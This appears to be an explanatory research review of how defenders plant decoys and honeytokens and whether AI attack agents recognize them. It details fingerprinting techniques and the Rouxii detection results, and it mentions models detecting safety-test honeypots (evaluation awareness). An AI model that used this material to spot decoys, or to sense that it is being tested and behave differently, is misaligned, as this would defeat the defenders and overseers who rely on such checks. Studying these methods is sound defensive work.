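# Can AI agents recognize decoys and honeypots in test networks?

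## What are decoys, and why are they placed in tests of AI intruders?

In computer security, a decoy is a fake asset, such as a server with no users or a password that opens nothing real, that defenders plant to expose anyone who touches it. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the subject, traces the practice back to at least the 1980s. Evaluators now also plant decoys in the networks where they test AI systems as attackers, to learn whether a defender would have caught the system at work.

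Suppose an AI agent has access to one office computer in a simulated company and has been told to gain control of the whole network. It lists the files in a shared folder, opens an old backup of passwords and finds twelve entries. Eleven belong to accounts that exist on the simulated network. The testers made up the twelfth as a decoy, and any attempt to log in with it alerts them. The agent may try all twelve in order, or start with the one that has "admin" in its name. If it skips the decoy, the testers have to work out why.

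### Honeytokens and honeypots

The fake password is a honeytoken, or canary, which is a piece of fake data that raises an alert when someone reads or uses it. Files, database records, web links and cloud access keys can all be honeytokens. In September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued its first guidance on decoys. *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) quotes CISA's definition of a honeytoken, which is based on the data having "no legitimate business use".

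A honeypot is larger. It is a fake or monitored system or service with no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspicious. CISA makes the same distinction, according to Zorz (2026), in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys*. The agency also uses "breadcrumb" for the saved connection or the line in a settings file that leads an intruder towards a decoy. Others use the terms more loosely. Bridges and colleagues, for instance, apply "canary" to a honeypot that serves as an early warning.

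Honeypots differ in how much an intruder can do inside them. A low-interaction honeypot is a program that imitates the surface of a service. It might show a login prompt and answer a few commands from a script. It is cheap and safe because it gives an intruder little to take over, but it is easy to recognize as a decoy. A high-interaction honeypot is generally a real machine that defenders isolate and watch closely. It is much harder to recognize, but it costs more to run, and an intruder who takes control of it can misuse a working computer. Medium-interaction honeypots offer some real functions and block the rest. CISA advises organisations not to lure intruders into a controlled environment until they have isolated infrastructure, mature logging and skilled staff.

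MITRE (2021), an American non-profit that does security research for the government, uses the term "pocket litter" for the documents, accounts and browser history that make a decoy environment look as if people use it. Without them, a decoy may have a fingerprint, an observable feature that distinguishes it from what it imitates.

### Another meaning of "honeypot"

AI safety researchers also use "honeypot" to mean a scenario that tempts a model to misbehave. Testers might ask a model to sort a company's email, let it find a password to its own controls, and make it appear that nobody is watching. They want to see whether the model will do something it isn't allowed to do.

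Leaving a decoy alone means opposite things in the two settings. An agent in a test network has orders to break in, so touching a decoy is a technical mistake, and avoiding one because it suspects a trap shows a skill that would make a real attack harder to catch. A model that leaves the bait alone in a temptation scenario appears to have behaved well. An intruder that spots a fake server may also conclude only that the network has a careful defender, whereas a model that sees through a temptation scenario has probably concluded that it is being tested, a belief that researchers call evaluation awareness.

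Some proposals combine the two. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, security executive Lenny Zeltser (2026) cites work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, on honeypots for a company's own AI agents. He reports that the institute's researchers called them "a promising and underused measure". The bait is a fake asset in a real network, and the agent that might take it hasn't been told to attack anyone. In another report from the institute, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) recommend "agent honeypots" of the older kind, which are decoy systems meant to attract autonomous attackers from outside.

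### Why a decoy gives a clean signal

Most organisations already log much of what happens on their networks, but the logs are hard to interpret. Bridges and colleagues describe an enormous volume of entries, many of which mean little alone, that people who know the particular network slowly piece together. Intruders are even harder to detect when they log in with stolen but valid passwords and use the administrative tools already on the machine. CISA gives this difficulty as the main reason for its guidance, as gHale (2026) notes in *Learning Cyber Decoy Strategies*.

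Decoys make a breach easier to recognize. In an example from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2021), defenders receive an alert about unusual activity on the account of an employee named Smith. The alert may be one of dozens that day. They must decide whether to look into it, and then whether the activity points to a breach or to Smith working late. A second alert concerns a decoy account for Jones, an employee who doesn't exist. Any activity on that account indicates a breach, so the defenders can respond at once.

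A decoy can be more useful than an ordinary alarm because legitimate users rarely set it off. Intrusions have a low base rate, so false alarms can outnumber real ones even if few legitimate sessions cause them. Suppose, with invented figures, that one session in 100,000 on a network is an intrusion, and that an alarm goes off in half of all intrusions and in one legitimate session in 1,000. Only about 0.5% of the alarms would be real. If the alarm were instead a decoy that still caught half of all intrusions but that legitimate users touched only once in ten million sessions, about 98% of the alarms would be real.

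How often a decoy causes false alarms depends on where it is placed. Zeltser, in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, warns that fake web addresses in shared documents cause the most, because staff click on links and indexing software fetches every address it finds.

### Decoys in test networks

A test network, or cyber range, is an isolated network where evaluators can run and record attacks safely. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for cloud accounts, has built one in Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Tracebit (2026) describes an account of roughly 300 resources, with names and settings that resemble those of a corporate production environment. The account has deliberate configuration mistakes that open ten separate routes of attack, and canaries are placed among the real resources.

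A language model acts on such a network through a harness, the software that turns the model's text into commands, runs them and returns the results. The harness also supplies the instructions and keeps the memory. Model and harness together make up the agent. Small, easily missed details of the harness can affect how the agent responds to decoys. For example, if the harness cuts long outputs short, the line with the fake password may never reach the model.

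A network like this has no defender and may have no employees. The decoy shows whether a real defender would have had a clear warning, and at what point in the attack. The testers don't need it to find the intruder, because they already know who that is.

This became pressing in 2026 because AI agents began to complete whole intrusions unaided. In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic had detected a group, which it assessed to be Chinese and state-sponsored, using the Claude Code agent to attack around thirty organisations. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that AI agents carried out some 80 to 90% of that operation, and that defenders know almost nothing yet about the traces such agents leave. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation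 of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, estimated that the attack would take people 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports success in every completed run, with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

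The April test measured whether an agent could finish an attack but not whether it could do so unnoticed. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would have triggered security alerts. For that reason, the AI Security Institute would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it announced plans for ranges with active monitoring. Where evaluators have scored attack and evasion separately, the scores have differed. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evasion. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 94% and 51%.

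This kind of evasion is part of stealth, an agent's ability to reach its goal without setting off the defender's detection. Decoys are an easy way to test for it, and the companies that sell them have a business reason to run such tests. Tracebit, one of these companies, calls offensive AI agents an existential threat to its business, because its product is worth little if agents can recognize its decoys. Tracebit has run much of the published work on live networks and has a commercial interest in the results.

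### What the record of a run contains

A defender in a real company sees only the alert, which may include the source IP address, the software used, the time and a rough location, depending on the type of honeytoken. Testers can also keep every command the agent issued, every result it read and any reasoning the model wrote down, and they know how the attack ended. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), a study of 773 runs in an AWS test account, recorded which of nine objectives each agent reached, how soon it reached them, how long the run took and what it cost in model fees. An earlier Tracebit benchmark of 951 runs compared the timing of the decoy alerts with that of the attacker's first critical action.

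Delayed alerts and refusals can both distort a test's results. Zeltser notes that alerts from one popular free type of fake AWS key arrive 2 to 30 minutes after the key is used, because they pass through Amazon's logs first. An agent may have finished its attack by then, so testers who go by arrival time could record a warning as late even though the agent touched the key early on. Some models also refuse to continue an attack, and a model that stops work leaves every decoy untouched. In its study of 773 runs, Tracebit excluded refusals and technical failures rather than counting them as successes for the defence.

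### From encounter to trip

A count of alerts records only the last of several steps that follow the planting of a decoy. The agent first encounters the decoy in something it reads. It may then recognize the decoy, which means judging that the asset is one, either in a verdict that testers ask for or in its own written reasoning. Next, it decides what to do about the asset. It trips the decoy if it touches or uses it in the way that raises the alert. Tracebit separates recognition from the decision in much the same way when it lists questions an attacking model might face: whether something is a canary, and then whether to avoid it.

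An agent that takes the fake password for a real one skips recognition and goes straight from encounter to trip. Another may write that the password looks planted and use it anyway, perhaps because its instructions tell it to try every credential, or because nothing bad happens to it when an alert goes off. A trip is therefore poor evidence that the agent was fooled. An agent can even trip a decoy without encountering it, if it writes a script that tries every password in a folder and never reads the file itself.

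An untouched decoy is harder to interpret because it has four possible explanations. The agent may never have seen it. It may have seen the decoy but not needed it because it had already found another way to the same goal. It may have wanted to use the decoy but lacked the time, tools or skill. Or it may have recognized the decoy and left it alone. Only this last case, avoidance, is evidence that an agent can see through deception.

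Counting every run without a trip as avoidance can overstate how often an agent avoids decoys. Suppose 40 of 100 runs end in a trip and 60 do not. The transcripts of those 60 show that the agent never opened the folder holding the decoy password in 30 runs, already had administrator rights when it found the password in 15, tried to log in but got the command wrong in 5, and suspected a trap and moved on in 10. The agent therefore encountered the decoy in 70 runs and avoided it in 10, a rate of about 14% rather than 60%.

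The first three explanations leave fairly plain traces. Testers can search the transcript for the decoy's name to see whether the agent ever read it, check what access the agent already had, and look for failed attempts. Inability is the least stable of the three because it depends on elicitation, which is testers' use of prompts, tools and hints to bring out the most a model can do. With a better harness, the agent that got the command wrong might have tripped the decoy.

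Recognition is the hardest to establish. A model does not write down everything that affects its choices, so it may recognize a decoy without mentioning it in the transcript. A remark that a file "could be a honeypot" is also weak evidence if the model says the same about real files. Testers can get firmer evidence by running the same attack many times with a working password in the file, and many times with a fake one in the same place. If the agent needs the password equally in both sets of runs and could use it in both, but leaves only the fake one alone, then something about the fake has revealed that it isn't real.

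## What gives a decoy away?

Researchers have published fingerprints of decoys for more than twenty years, mostly from honeypots on the open internet. Bridges and colleagues sort them into four categories by the evidence they use. The first three are what a system claims to be and contains, how it responds, and what it can't do because no working computer is producing the responses. The fourth combines several such clues using a statistical classifier or a language model.

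Most of this work concerns honeypots, because a server gives an intruder a lot to observe. A honeytoken does nothing until someone uses it, so until then an intruder can judge it only by its name, location, contents and any records the system keeps about it.

### Signatures of known software

The most reliable fingerprints identify a particular honeypot program. Many honeypots run free software, so anyone can install a copy and study its responses. An uncustomized copy may send the same banner, or opening line of text, to everyone who connects. Morishita, Hoizumi and colleagues (2019), in *Detect Me If You... Oh Wait*, used 20 signatures, 17 of their own and three from the scanning tool Nmap, to recognize 14 honeypot programs by their default banners, web pages and error messages. Some of the programs put the same fixed timestamp on every web page, and there is no reason for a working server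 to do this. The signatures produced 19,208 matches in internet-wide scans from spring 2018, but none when the researchers tried them on the servers behind 10,000 popular websites, on official software download sites and on university mail servers.

An operator can usually change a banner in a settings file. It is harder to remove differences in how a program handles a protocol, the set of rules by which two computers exchange messages. Protocol standards leave some details open, so two programs can both follow the rules and still respond differently. Honeypots that imitated OpenSSH, the most common program for remote logins, relied on a general-purpose library that was not designed to match it exactly. For example, OpenSSH once filled the spare space in one of its opening messages with random bytes. Its developers later switched to zeros because randomness there had no security value, and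 the honeypot developers missed the change. An intruder can detect such a difference before logging in, even if the system behind the login is realistic.

Researchers first found these differences one at a time. Honeyd, a honeypot framework from 2004, disguised itself against scanning tools, but others learned to recognize it by its delays. Vetterl and Clayton automated the search in *Bitter Harvest* (2018). They generated many opening messages, some deliberately malformed, and sent them to real servers and honeypots in the laboratory. They made almost 158 million attempts for the SSH remote-login protocol alone. They turned each response into a list of numbers and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which was 1 for responses that matched and lower the more they differed. For each protocol, they chose the message that drew the most dissimilar responses from the different programs and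 sent it to servers across the internet.

Vetterl and Clayton identified 7,605 honeypots at 6,125 addresses by sending a single packet to each server. The honeypots ran nine programs. Of the 7,605, 3,660 imitated web servers, 2,779 imitated SSH servers and the rest imitated Telnet, an older remote-login service. For SSH, the method had an equal error rate of 1.83%, meaning that at one threshold setting it wrongly flagged 1.83% of other servers and missed 1.83% of honeypots. For the final count, they removed the random parts of each response and accepted only exact matches. The packets left no meaningful entries in the honeypots' logs, so an operator would not have known that someone had recognized the decoy.

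The method works on low- and medium-interaction honeypots, which imitate a service. Vetterl and Clayton thought the only robust fix was for honeypots to run the same code as the systems they imitate, and they adapted OpenSSH for this purpose.

### Why published fingerprints keep working

Even after an update removes a fingerprint, honeypots whose operators haven't installed it remain recognizable to anyone who has read the original research (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, *Rouxii*, 2026). In January 2018, Vetterl and Clayton found 758 honeypots running a program called Kippo, and 72% of them still had a fingerprint that had been public since 2014. Kippo's developer had stopped work on it in 2015 and was recommending a successor, Cowrie. Only 53% of the Cowrie honeypots had the improvements made seven months earlier.

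In *Counting Outdated Honeypots*, Vetterl, Clayton and Walden (2019) were surprised to find honeypots running old software, because they expected security professionals to look after their own systems. Most updates to these programs were made to remove fingerprints that criminals had found. The paper traces much of the fingerprinting problem to installation scripts, which copy the same settings to every machine. In one scan, 83% of SSH honeypots reported a software version that was the default of either the honeypot or its installation script. The most common machine name came from T-Pot, a bundle of honeypots from Deutsche Telekom, and a web search for the name led to T-Pot's source code. Deutsche Telekom changed its settings after hearing of the problem. Scripts had also copied cryptographic keys that should be unique to each machine. In the same scan, 1,006 honeypots shared 71 keys, so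 an intruder who recognized one honeypot could recognize others by their key.

Some operators know that their honeypots are recognizable and don't mind. Morishita and colleagues contacted 11 operators, and four replied. The technology chief of a well-known threat-monitoring centre told them that "detection by attackers is not a big issue". A national research institute hadn't known about the problem, but it ran other honeypots, including high-interaction ones, for more sophisticated attackers. Eighty percent of the default honeypots that the researchers traced in academic networks in August 2017 were still running a year later.

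A honeypot on the open internet can collect useful statistics on automated attacks even if skilled intruders avoid it. But Morishita and colleagues argue that its operator can't tell what the honeypot is missing. The problem is worse for a decoy inside a company network, because there may be only one intruder to catch.

### Names, surroundings and contents

Even if a decoy's software is flawless, its location or number of open ports can give it away. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) surveyed internet-connected industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps, fuel tanks and electrical substations. These computers normally sit at the site they control, so an address in a commercial data centre is suspicious. They are also specialized and need few network services. About 94% of the systems surveyed had 30 or fewer open ports,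 the numbered points at which a machine accepts connections, and the researchers treated any system with more as a probable honeypot.

Mladenov and colleagues used such clues together with known signatures to estimate that honeypots made up 15% of about 140,000 exposed systems in April 2024 and 25% of about 150,000 in January 2025. Location and open ports alone would have caught 99.8% of the 1,612 imitation fuel-tank gauges identified, so the signatures added little. A honeypot may therefore still be recognizable even if its operator changes every default setting. The comparison does not show how many real systems the same clues wrongly flag.

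Within a company network, an intruder can compare a machine with its neighbours. *An Attack-Driven Incident Response and Defense System (ADIRDS)* (2025) gives the example of a honeypot running Windows 7 in an organisation that uses Windows 10, and warns that a machine with too many vulnerabilities looks "like a playground". A machine's own features can also be inconsistent. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025) describes honeypots that advertise one operating system while their network traffic has the characteristics of another. Bridges and colleagues mention small household devices that apparently run several databases at once.

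A decoy's contents can be as revealing as its surroundings. Some honeypots come with a standard set of folders and user accounts, and many lack what Bridges and colleagues call "lived-in content", such as the applications and files that build up as people work. These signs are useful because a convincing history takes effort to invent. The pocket litter that MITRE describes is meant to supply that history.

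Metadata, the information a system keeps about its files and accounts, may show that nobody uses an asset. Tracebit gives the example of a canary whose last-access date is six months old. A real key that a backup program used every night would have a recent date. This clue is hard to avoid because a decoy makes a good alarm only if legitimate users leave it alone. Defenders can have software access the decoy regularly to keep the date recent, but then they have to exclude that activity from their alerts.

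### Behaviour and isolation

Some honeypots are too easy to enter. Vetterl and colleagues tried six common passwords on 1,212 Cowrie honeypots that they had already identified, and got into 71% of them. The operators wanted to watch what intruders do after logging in, so they had a reason to accept almost anyone, whereas a careful administrator tries to keep intruders out.

Other decoys give responses that are too static or badly timed. A command that shows a computer's running programs should update its display continually, but Bridges and colleagues describe honeypots on which it prints a fixed table. Delays on Honeyd's simulated network differed from real ones by as much as a factor of ten. *InferD* (2026) presents a honeypot that imitates a server running an AI model. The paper notes that a response within milliseconds would expose the honeypot, because a real model needs seconds to generate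 text. It also lists repeated responses as a weakness.

A simulated computer may also fail to keep a record of what earlier commands changed. On a real computer, a newly saved file appears in the next listing of its folder, but a program that answers each command from a template may have no record of the file. Honeypots that use a language model to write their responses can also contradict something from earlier in the session.

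Isolation is harder to disguise. Bridges and colleagues trace this clue to 2004, when email spammers who wanted to hide behind other people's servers were using a tool called Honeypot Hunter. The tool checked whether a server had really made an outside connection it reported. A honeypot that only simulated the connection failed the check. A language model can likewise generate a message saying a download succeeded when nothing has arrived.

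Defenders restrict a honeypot's outside connections because an intruder could otherwise use it to attack someone else. Morishita and colleagues found 21 poorly configured honeypots that attackers appeared to be using to store and distribute malicious software. An operator who removes the restrictions to make a decoy more convincing risks similar misuse.

Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, tested how much an intruder learns from each stage of an attack. Their network had 8 honeypots and 12 real but deliberately vulnerable machines. Before login, a check of protocol behaviour caught half the honeypots and flagged no real machines. After login, a second check tested whether commands had consistent, lasting effects and whether the machine could connect outwards. It classified 8 honeypots and 8 real machines without a mistake.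 But the researchers had let the real machines connect outwards and blocked the honeypots from doing so. The perfect score therefore partly reflects how they built the network, and it is weak evidence of how well the check would work at a company that also restricts outgoing traffic from its real servers.

### What a language model adds to a scanner

A conventional scanner compares responses with a list of signatures. It is fast and consistent, but it can't assess whether a payroll document belongs on a machine that supposedly controls a heating system. A language model can read the document and the names of the machine and its neighbours, and check whether they make sense together. Tracebit expects AI to use this ability to find canaries that don't fit their surroundings.

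Software could combine clues before language models existed. Bridges and colleagues describe classifiers that used response times, available services and other measurements to identify honeypots with high accuracy. The classifiers' designers had to choose the measurements in advance and collect labelled examples of honeypots and real servers. A language model can consider a clue that nobody listed, such as a joke in a file that no employee would have written.

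There is some evidence that language models can identify what gives a honeypot away. *Beekeeper* (Ilg, Germek and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to help defenders find weaknesses in their own honeypots. According to Bridges and colleagues, the system found that honeypots often gave themselves away when an intruder tried to download and use a file. Bridges and colleagues infer that attackers could also use language models to fingerprint honeypots automatically.

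Agents may fail to recognize a honeypot even when they have access to the evidence. In the *Rouxii* experiment, agents correctly identified 19% of honeypots on their own and 97% when their instructions explained the known fingerprints. In Xie and colleagues' study, the agent called conventional software that scored each machine, so the model didn't have to interpret the fingerprints. An agent can therefore combine a scanner's precision on known signatures with its own judgement of names and documents, but that judgement needs separate testing.

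### Real systems look suspicious too

Each of these clues also occurs on real systems. Company networks contain abandoned accounts, half-finished projects and servers that staff are afraid to switch off. Many programs now run in containers, packages that hold one application and little else, and a container may look as empty as a simple honeypot.

| Clue | Real systems that can share it |
|---|---|
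| Known software signature | Old versions of the imitated program; devices with unusual settings |
| Odd name or placement | Test machines; servers inherited from an acquired company |
| Empty or generic contents | New installations; stripped-down containers |
| No sign of use | Abandoned accounts; emergency passwords; old backups |
| Easy entry | Devices that still have their factory password |
| Static or slow responses | Overloaded servers; simple embedded devices |
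| Loss of state | Containers that reset; services spread across several machines |
| No outside connections | Servers behind a strict firewall |

Even protocol signatures can mislead. Real copies of OpenSSH from before the switch to zeros use random filler, as the honeypots do. Some real servers share cryptographic keys with one another, as honeypots do. Mladenov and colleagues found that about 1% of the industrial devices they had classed as real matched a published signature for the Conpot honeypot. Most of these were on the networks of two Turkish internet providers, where an unusual configuration might explain the match, though some may be honeypots the researchers missed. The researchers were also cautious about university addresses, because campuses have both real control systems and research honeypots.

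False alarms matter more to an intruder when decoys are rare, as they do to a defender when intrusions are rare. Xie and colleagues tried a simple check that used only banners. It caught 3 of the 8 honeypots (38%) and wrongly flagged 1 of the 12 real machines (8%), so three of its four warnings were correct.

Suppose an agent uses this check in a company with 1,000 servers, of which 10 are honeypots. It flags about 4 honeypots and 79 real servers, so only about 5% of its warnings are correct, even though its detection and false-alarm rates are the same as before. An agent that avoids every flagged machine gives up 79 real targets and can still run into 6 honeypots. The 8% false-alarm rate comes from one mistake among twelve machines, so the true rate could be very different, but even a rate of 1% would produce about 10 false warnings for every 4 correct ones.

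Several weak clues together can be more reliable than one. The check flags honeypots 4.75 times as often as real servers (38% divided by 8%), so a warning multiplies the odds that a server is a honeypot by 4.75. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, one warning raises the probability from 1% to about 5%. A second independent clue of the same strength raises it to 19%, and a third raises it to 52%, so the agent would still be wrong about almost half the servers it rejected after three clues.

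The calculation also assumes that the clues are independent, which they often aren't. An abandoned server is likely to have old software, a stale last-access date and no recent files, all because people stopped using it. An agent that counts these as three separate reasons for suspicion will be too confident that the server is a decoy. A different kind of evidence, such as an unusual protocol response, would be more informative than another sign of neglect.

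A precise signature avoids most of this problem. Morishita and colleagues found no matches among 8,581 web servers behind popular sites. By a standard statistical rule, this suggests a false-alarm rate of at most about 1 in 2,900. At that rate, the 990 real servers would produce fewer than one false warning on average. Old or unusual machines inside a company may produce more, and the signature would catch only honeypots still using the default settings.

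How many false alarms an intruder should accept depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Vetterl and Clayton suggest that a real attacker would reject more genuine servers than their method did, to be surer of avoiding honeypots. Someone scanning the whole internet loses little by doing this, because they have millions of other targets. For an agent inside one company, a suspicious-looking password may be the only way forward.

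## Do models recognize honeypots without being told the signs?

In the most direct test so far, the *Rouxii* experiment by Cordeiro and colleagues, models mostly didn't recognize honeypots without being told the signs. They identified 19% of honeypots on their own and 97% with an explanation of the fingerprints. Because the explanation helped so much, the higher figure is weak evidence of what a model can figure out for itself.

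### How the Rouxii experiment worked

In Rouxii, the harness in this experiment, a language model chooses which fixed programs to run in an attack and interprets their output. The researchers used mid-sized versions of gemma4, qwen3.6 and deepseek-r1, three open-weight models, which anyone can download. These versions have 27 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and none had special training in hacking.

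Every run used the same target computer, on which the researchers switched services on and off. Its SSH remote-login service was a Cowrie honeypot, a real OpenSSH server or missing. The computer could also run Conpot, GasPot, both or neither. Conpot is a honeypot that imitates an industrial controller and offers a web page and two machinery-control services, Modbus and S7. GasPot imitates a fuel tank gauge. This gave 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The researchers dropped the one with no services, which left eleven network setups, and repeated the whole experiment for twelve cycles.

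Each run began with a scan for services that accept connections. The model then picked programs to query those services, read the results and labeled each service "honeypot", "real" or "absent". At the end, the agent answered a questionnaire about what it believed and what it would do next, with and without a warning about honeypots. The researchers also studied attacks on honeypots that the agents had detected, and they reported the flaws they found to the honeypots' developers.

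Both groups of agents had the same models, targets, programs and sequence of steps. The unaided group saw the programs' raw output. For the informed group, software labelled any known fingerprints in that output, and the prompt defined the labels and gave a rule for turning them into verdicts. Both groups had "honeypot" on their list of possible answers, so even the unaided agents had a reason to consider it. The 19% therefore measures how well they answered when asked, and an agent that isn't asked might do worse.

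Cordeiro and colleagues also tested two existing harnesses, PentestGPT and HackingBuddy, using the same models but without explaining fingerprints to them. Twelve full cycles should have produced 1,260 reports, 105 per cycle, but 40 PentestGPT runs ended without one. An extra 324 HackingBuddy runs brought the total to 1,544 reports.

### Results by service and model

The table shows how many honeypots the Rouxii agents identified.

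| Service | gemma4, unaided | qwen3.6, unaided | deepseek-r1, unaided | All unaided | All informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH (Cowrie) | 48 of 48 | 20 of 48 | 30 of 48 | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| Web page (Conpot) | 0 of 72 | 24 of 72 | 58 of 72 | 82 of 216 (38%) | 215 of 216 (99.5%) |
| Modbus (Conpot) | 0 of 72 | 0 of 72 | 0 of 72 | 0 of 216 (0%) | 194 of 216 (90%) |
| S7 (Conpot) | 0 of 72 | 4 of 72 | 0 of 72 | 4 of 216 (2%) | 215 of 216 (99.5%) |
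| Fuel-tank gauge (GasPot) | 0 of 72 | 5 of 72 | 0 of 72 | 5 of 216 (2%) | 214 of 216 (99%) |
| Total | 48 of 336 (14%) | 53 of 336 (16%) | 88 of 336 (26%) | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |

The overall 19% averages very different results. Unaided, gemma4 identified every SSH honeypot but none of the 288 industrial services. The reported unaided rate for industrial honeypots is 11%, but 82 of the 91 successes were on Conpot's web page. On the three services that use industrial protocols, the unaided agents identified 9 of 648 honeypots, or 1.4%. Among the informed agents, gemma4 and qwen3.6 made no mistakes on honeypots. All 29 misses came from deepseek-r1, 22 of them on Modbus.

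In every cycle, the unaided group identified at most 23.8% of the honeypots, and the informed group identified at least 94.0%. But each cycle used the same three honeypot programs, so the repetition doesn't show how agents would do against other honeypots.

False alarms were rarer in the informed group. The unaided agents called the real SSH server a honeypot in 7 of the 142 cases where they judged it (4.9%), and the informed agents did so in 1 of 142 (0.7%). With only eight false alarms in total, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time even if the explanation had no effect on them. The result is good evidence that the explanation didn't make agents suspicious of everything, and weaker evidence that it made them more accurate about real servers.

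### Clues the models found unaided

Some of the unaided agents' reasoning was sound. Gemma4 noticed that an SSH service had accepted several unrelated usernames, including a nonsensical one, and called this "characteristic of a honeypot". In a PentestGPT run, the same model noticed that a fuel-tank gauge gave the same response to every message. Qwen3.6, running in HackingBuddy, found that a standard file-search command rejected an ordinary option. It recognized that a honeypot could explain this, but so could a stripped-down container.

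In the SSH case, one of Rouxii's fixed programs tried a made-up username for both groups. Gemma4 therefore didn't have to come up with the test, but it did have to understand why a successful login was suspicious.

Other correct verdicts had poor reasons. Qwen3.6, running in PentestGPT, suspected Conpot's web page because it had last changed in 1993 and its clock showed a "future" date in July 2026. The 1993 date is a known fingerprint. The 2026 date was probably the day of the test, which the model mistook for a future date because its training data ended earlier. In another PentestGPT run, qwen3.6 identified an S7 honeypot because the service accepted a connection and then stayed silent. A real controller might also have stayed silent if the agent had used the wrong tool.

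Cordeiro and colleagues checked whether agents gave at least one piece of evidence for each honeypot verdict, which they call grounding. This separates reasoned answers from bare labels. But qwen3.6's two weak clues would also count as evidence, so a grounded verdict can still be correct by chance.

### Was the evidence there all along?

The researchers' main explanation for the gap is that both groups had the evidence, but only the informed group knew how to interpret it. They conclude that "framing, not evidence, is the binding constraint on detection". Their software found at least one labelled signal behind 1,232 of the unaided group's 1,237 "honeypot" or "real" verdicts and 1,247 of the informed group's 1,252. On industrial services, the figures were 853 of 857 and 861 of 861.

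The results for Conpot's web page support this reading. The page has a last-modified date in 1993, which looks odd to anyone who knows what that date means, even if they have never heard of Conpot. The three models received the same kind of output, but deepseek-r1 identified the page as a honeypot 58 times out of 72, qwen3.6 24 times and gemma4 never.

"Framing" is a less convincing explanation for fingerprints that look ordinary. One of Conpot's fingerprints is the default name it gives to an imaginary industrial plant. The name appears in the raw output, but it is evidence of a honeypot only to someone who knows that Conpot uses it. An agent without that fact is missing knowledge, which the informed prompt supplied, rather than failing to interpret the evidence. Cordeiro and colleagues come close to this view elsewhere in the paper, where they attribute the poor results on industrial protocols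 to a knowledge gap in the models.

Gemma4's results fit the same explanation. It could reason that a login service shouldn't accept a nonexistent user, but it had no comparable basis for judging how a fuel-tank gauge should behave. The models' training data probably also contained far more text about SSH than about industrial protocols.

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of knowledge and suspicion, because the informed prompt supplied facts about honeypots and also raised the possibility of deception. A third group given a general warning but no fingerprints would have shown how much the warning contributed.

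It is also hard to know whether the unaided agents worked out their clues during the test or remembered them from training. Many fingerprints of popular open-source honeypots were public long before these models existed, so the training data may have included them. The 19% therefore probably reflects both reasoning and recall.

### Stalls and verdicts

PentestGPT identified 106 of 1,008 honeypots (11%). HackingBuddy, which starts with an SSH login and tries to gain administrator rights, identified 31 of 198 (16%). Both figures are close to the unaided Rouxii result, but they have different causes.

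PentestGPT returned a verdict for only 382 of the 1,008 honeypots (38%). It stalled on another 511, meaning it never got a response it could judge. For the other 115, it made claims about a service it had never properly contacted. Industrial honeypots respond only to messages in their own protocol, but PentestGPT mostly used general-purpose connection tools, so it would open a connection, receive nothing and keep trying. With deepseek-r1, it averaged almost two and a half hours per run, while unaided Rouxii averaged about five minutes.

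Cordeiro and colleagues treat these stalls as a sign that honeypots are effective against an unsuspecting attacker. That conclusion is too strong, because deception may have played no part in the stalls. A real controller could also ignore a message it can't read, and the experiment had no real controllers for comparison.

The 11% detection rate counts every stall as a miss, even though a stalled agent never judged whether the service was real. If only the 382 verdicts count, PentestGPT identified 28% of the honeypots. That figure is also biased, because it leaves out most of the industrial services, which PentestGPT had the most trouble using. The clearest way to report such results is to give the number of verdicts and stalls alongside the detection rate.

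*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) reports the same difficulty with a small model. In one test, a group of agents attacked a mock records service protected by a decoy key, and none exported any records. But all 90 of their export requests went to an address that didn't exist, so the attack would have failed even without any defence. Ghifiardi concludes that when an attack fails, separate evidence is needed to show why.

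HackingBuddy reached more verdicts, but they were almost unrelated to whether a server was a honeypot. It flagged 31 of 198 honeypots and 35 of 198 real SSH servers, and it flagged slightly more real servers than honeypots with each of the three models. PentestGPT did no better on SSH, flagging 8 of 144 honeypots and 19 of 144 real servers. Correct verdicts from agents like these therefore aren't evidence that they recognize honeypots.

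By this standard, the unaided Rouxii agents showed some ability to recognize SSH honeypots, flagging 68% of the honeypots and about 5% of the real servers. All three harnesses used the same models, so the comparison also shows how much the harness can matter. Rouxii likely did better in part because its fixed login program produced a clear clue, while the other two harnesses left the agent to gather its own evidence.

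### What the 97% measures

The informed agents had little left to discover, because software had already found and labelled the fingerprints, and the rule stated which labels indicated a honeypot. Under the rule, for example, a login service that accepted a made-up user counted as a honeypot, as did a web page with Conpot's default date. A short conventional program could apply the same rule, and the researchers recorded a rule-based verdict for comparison.

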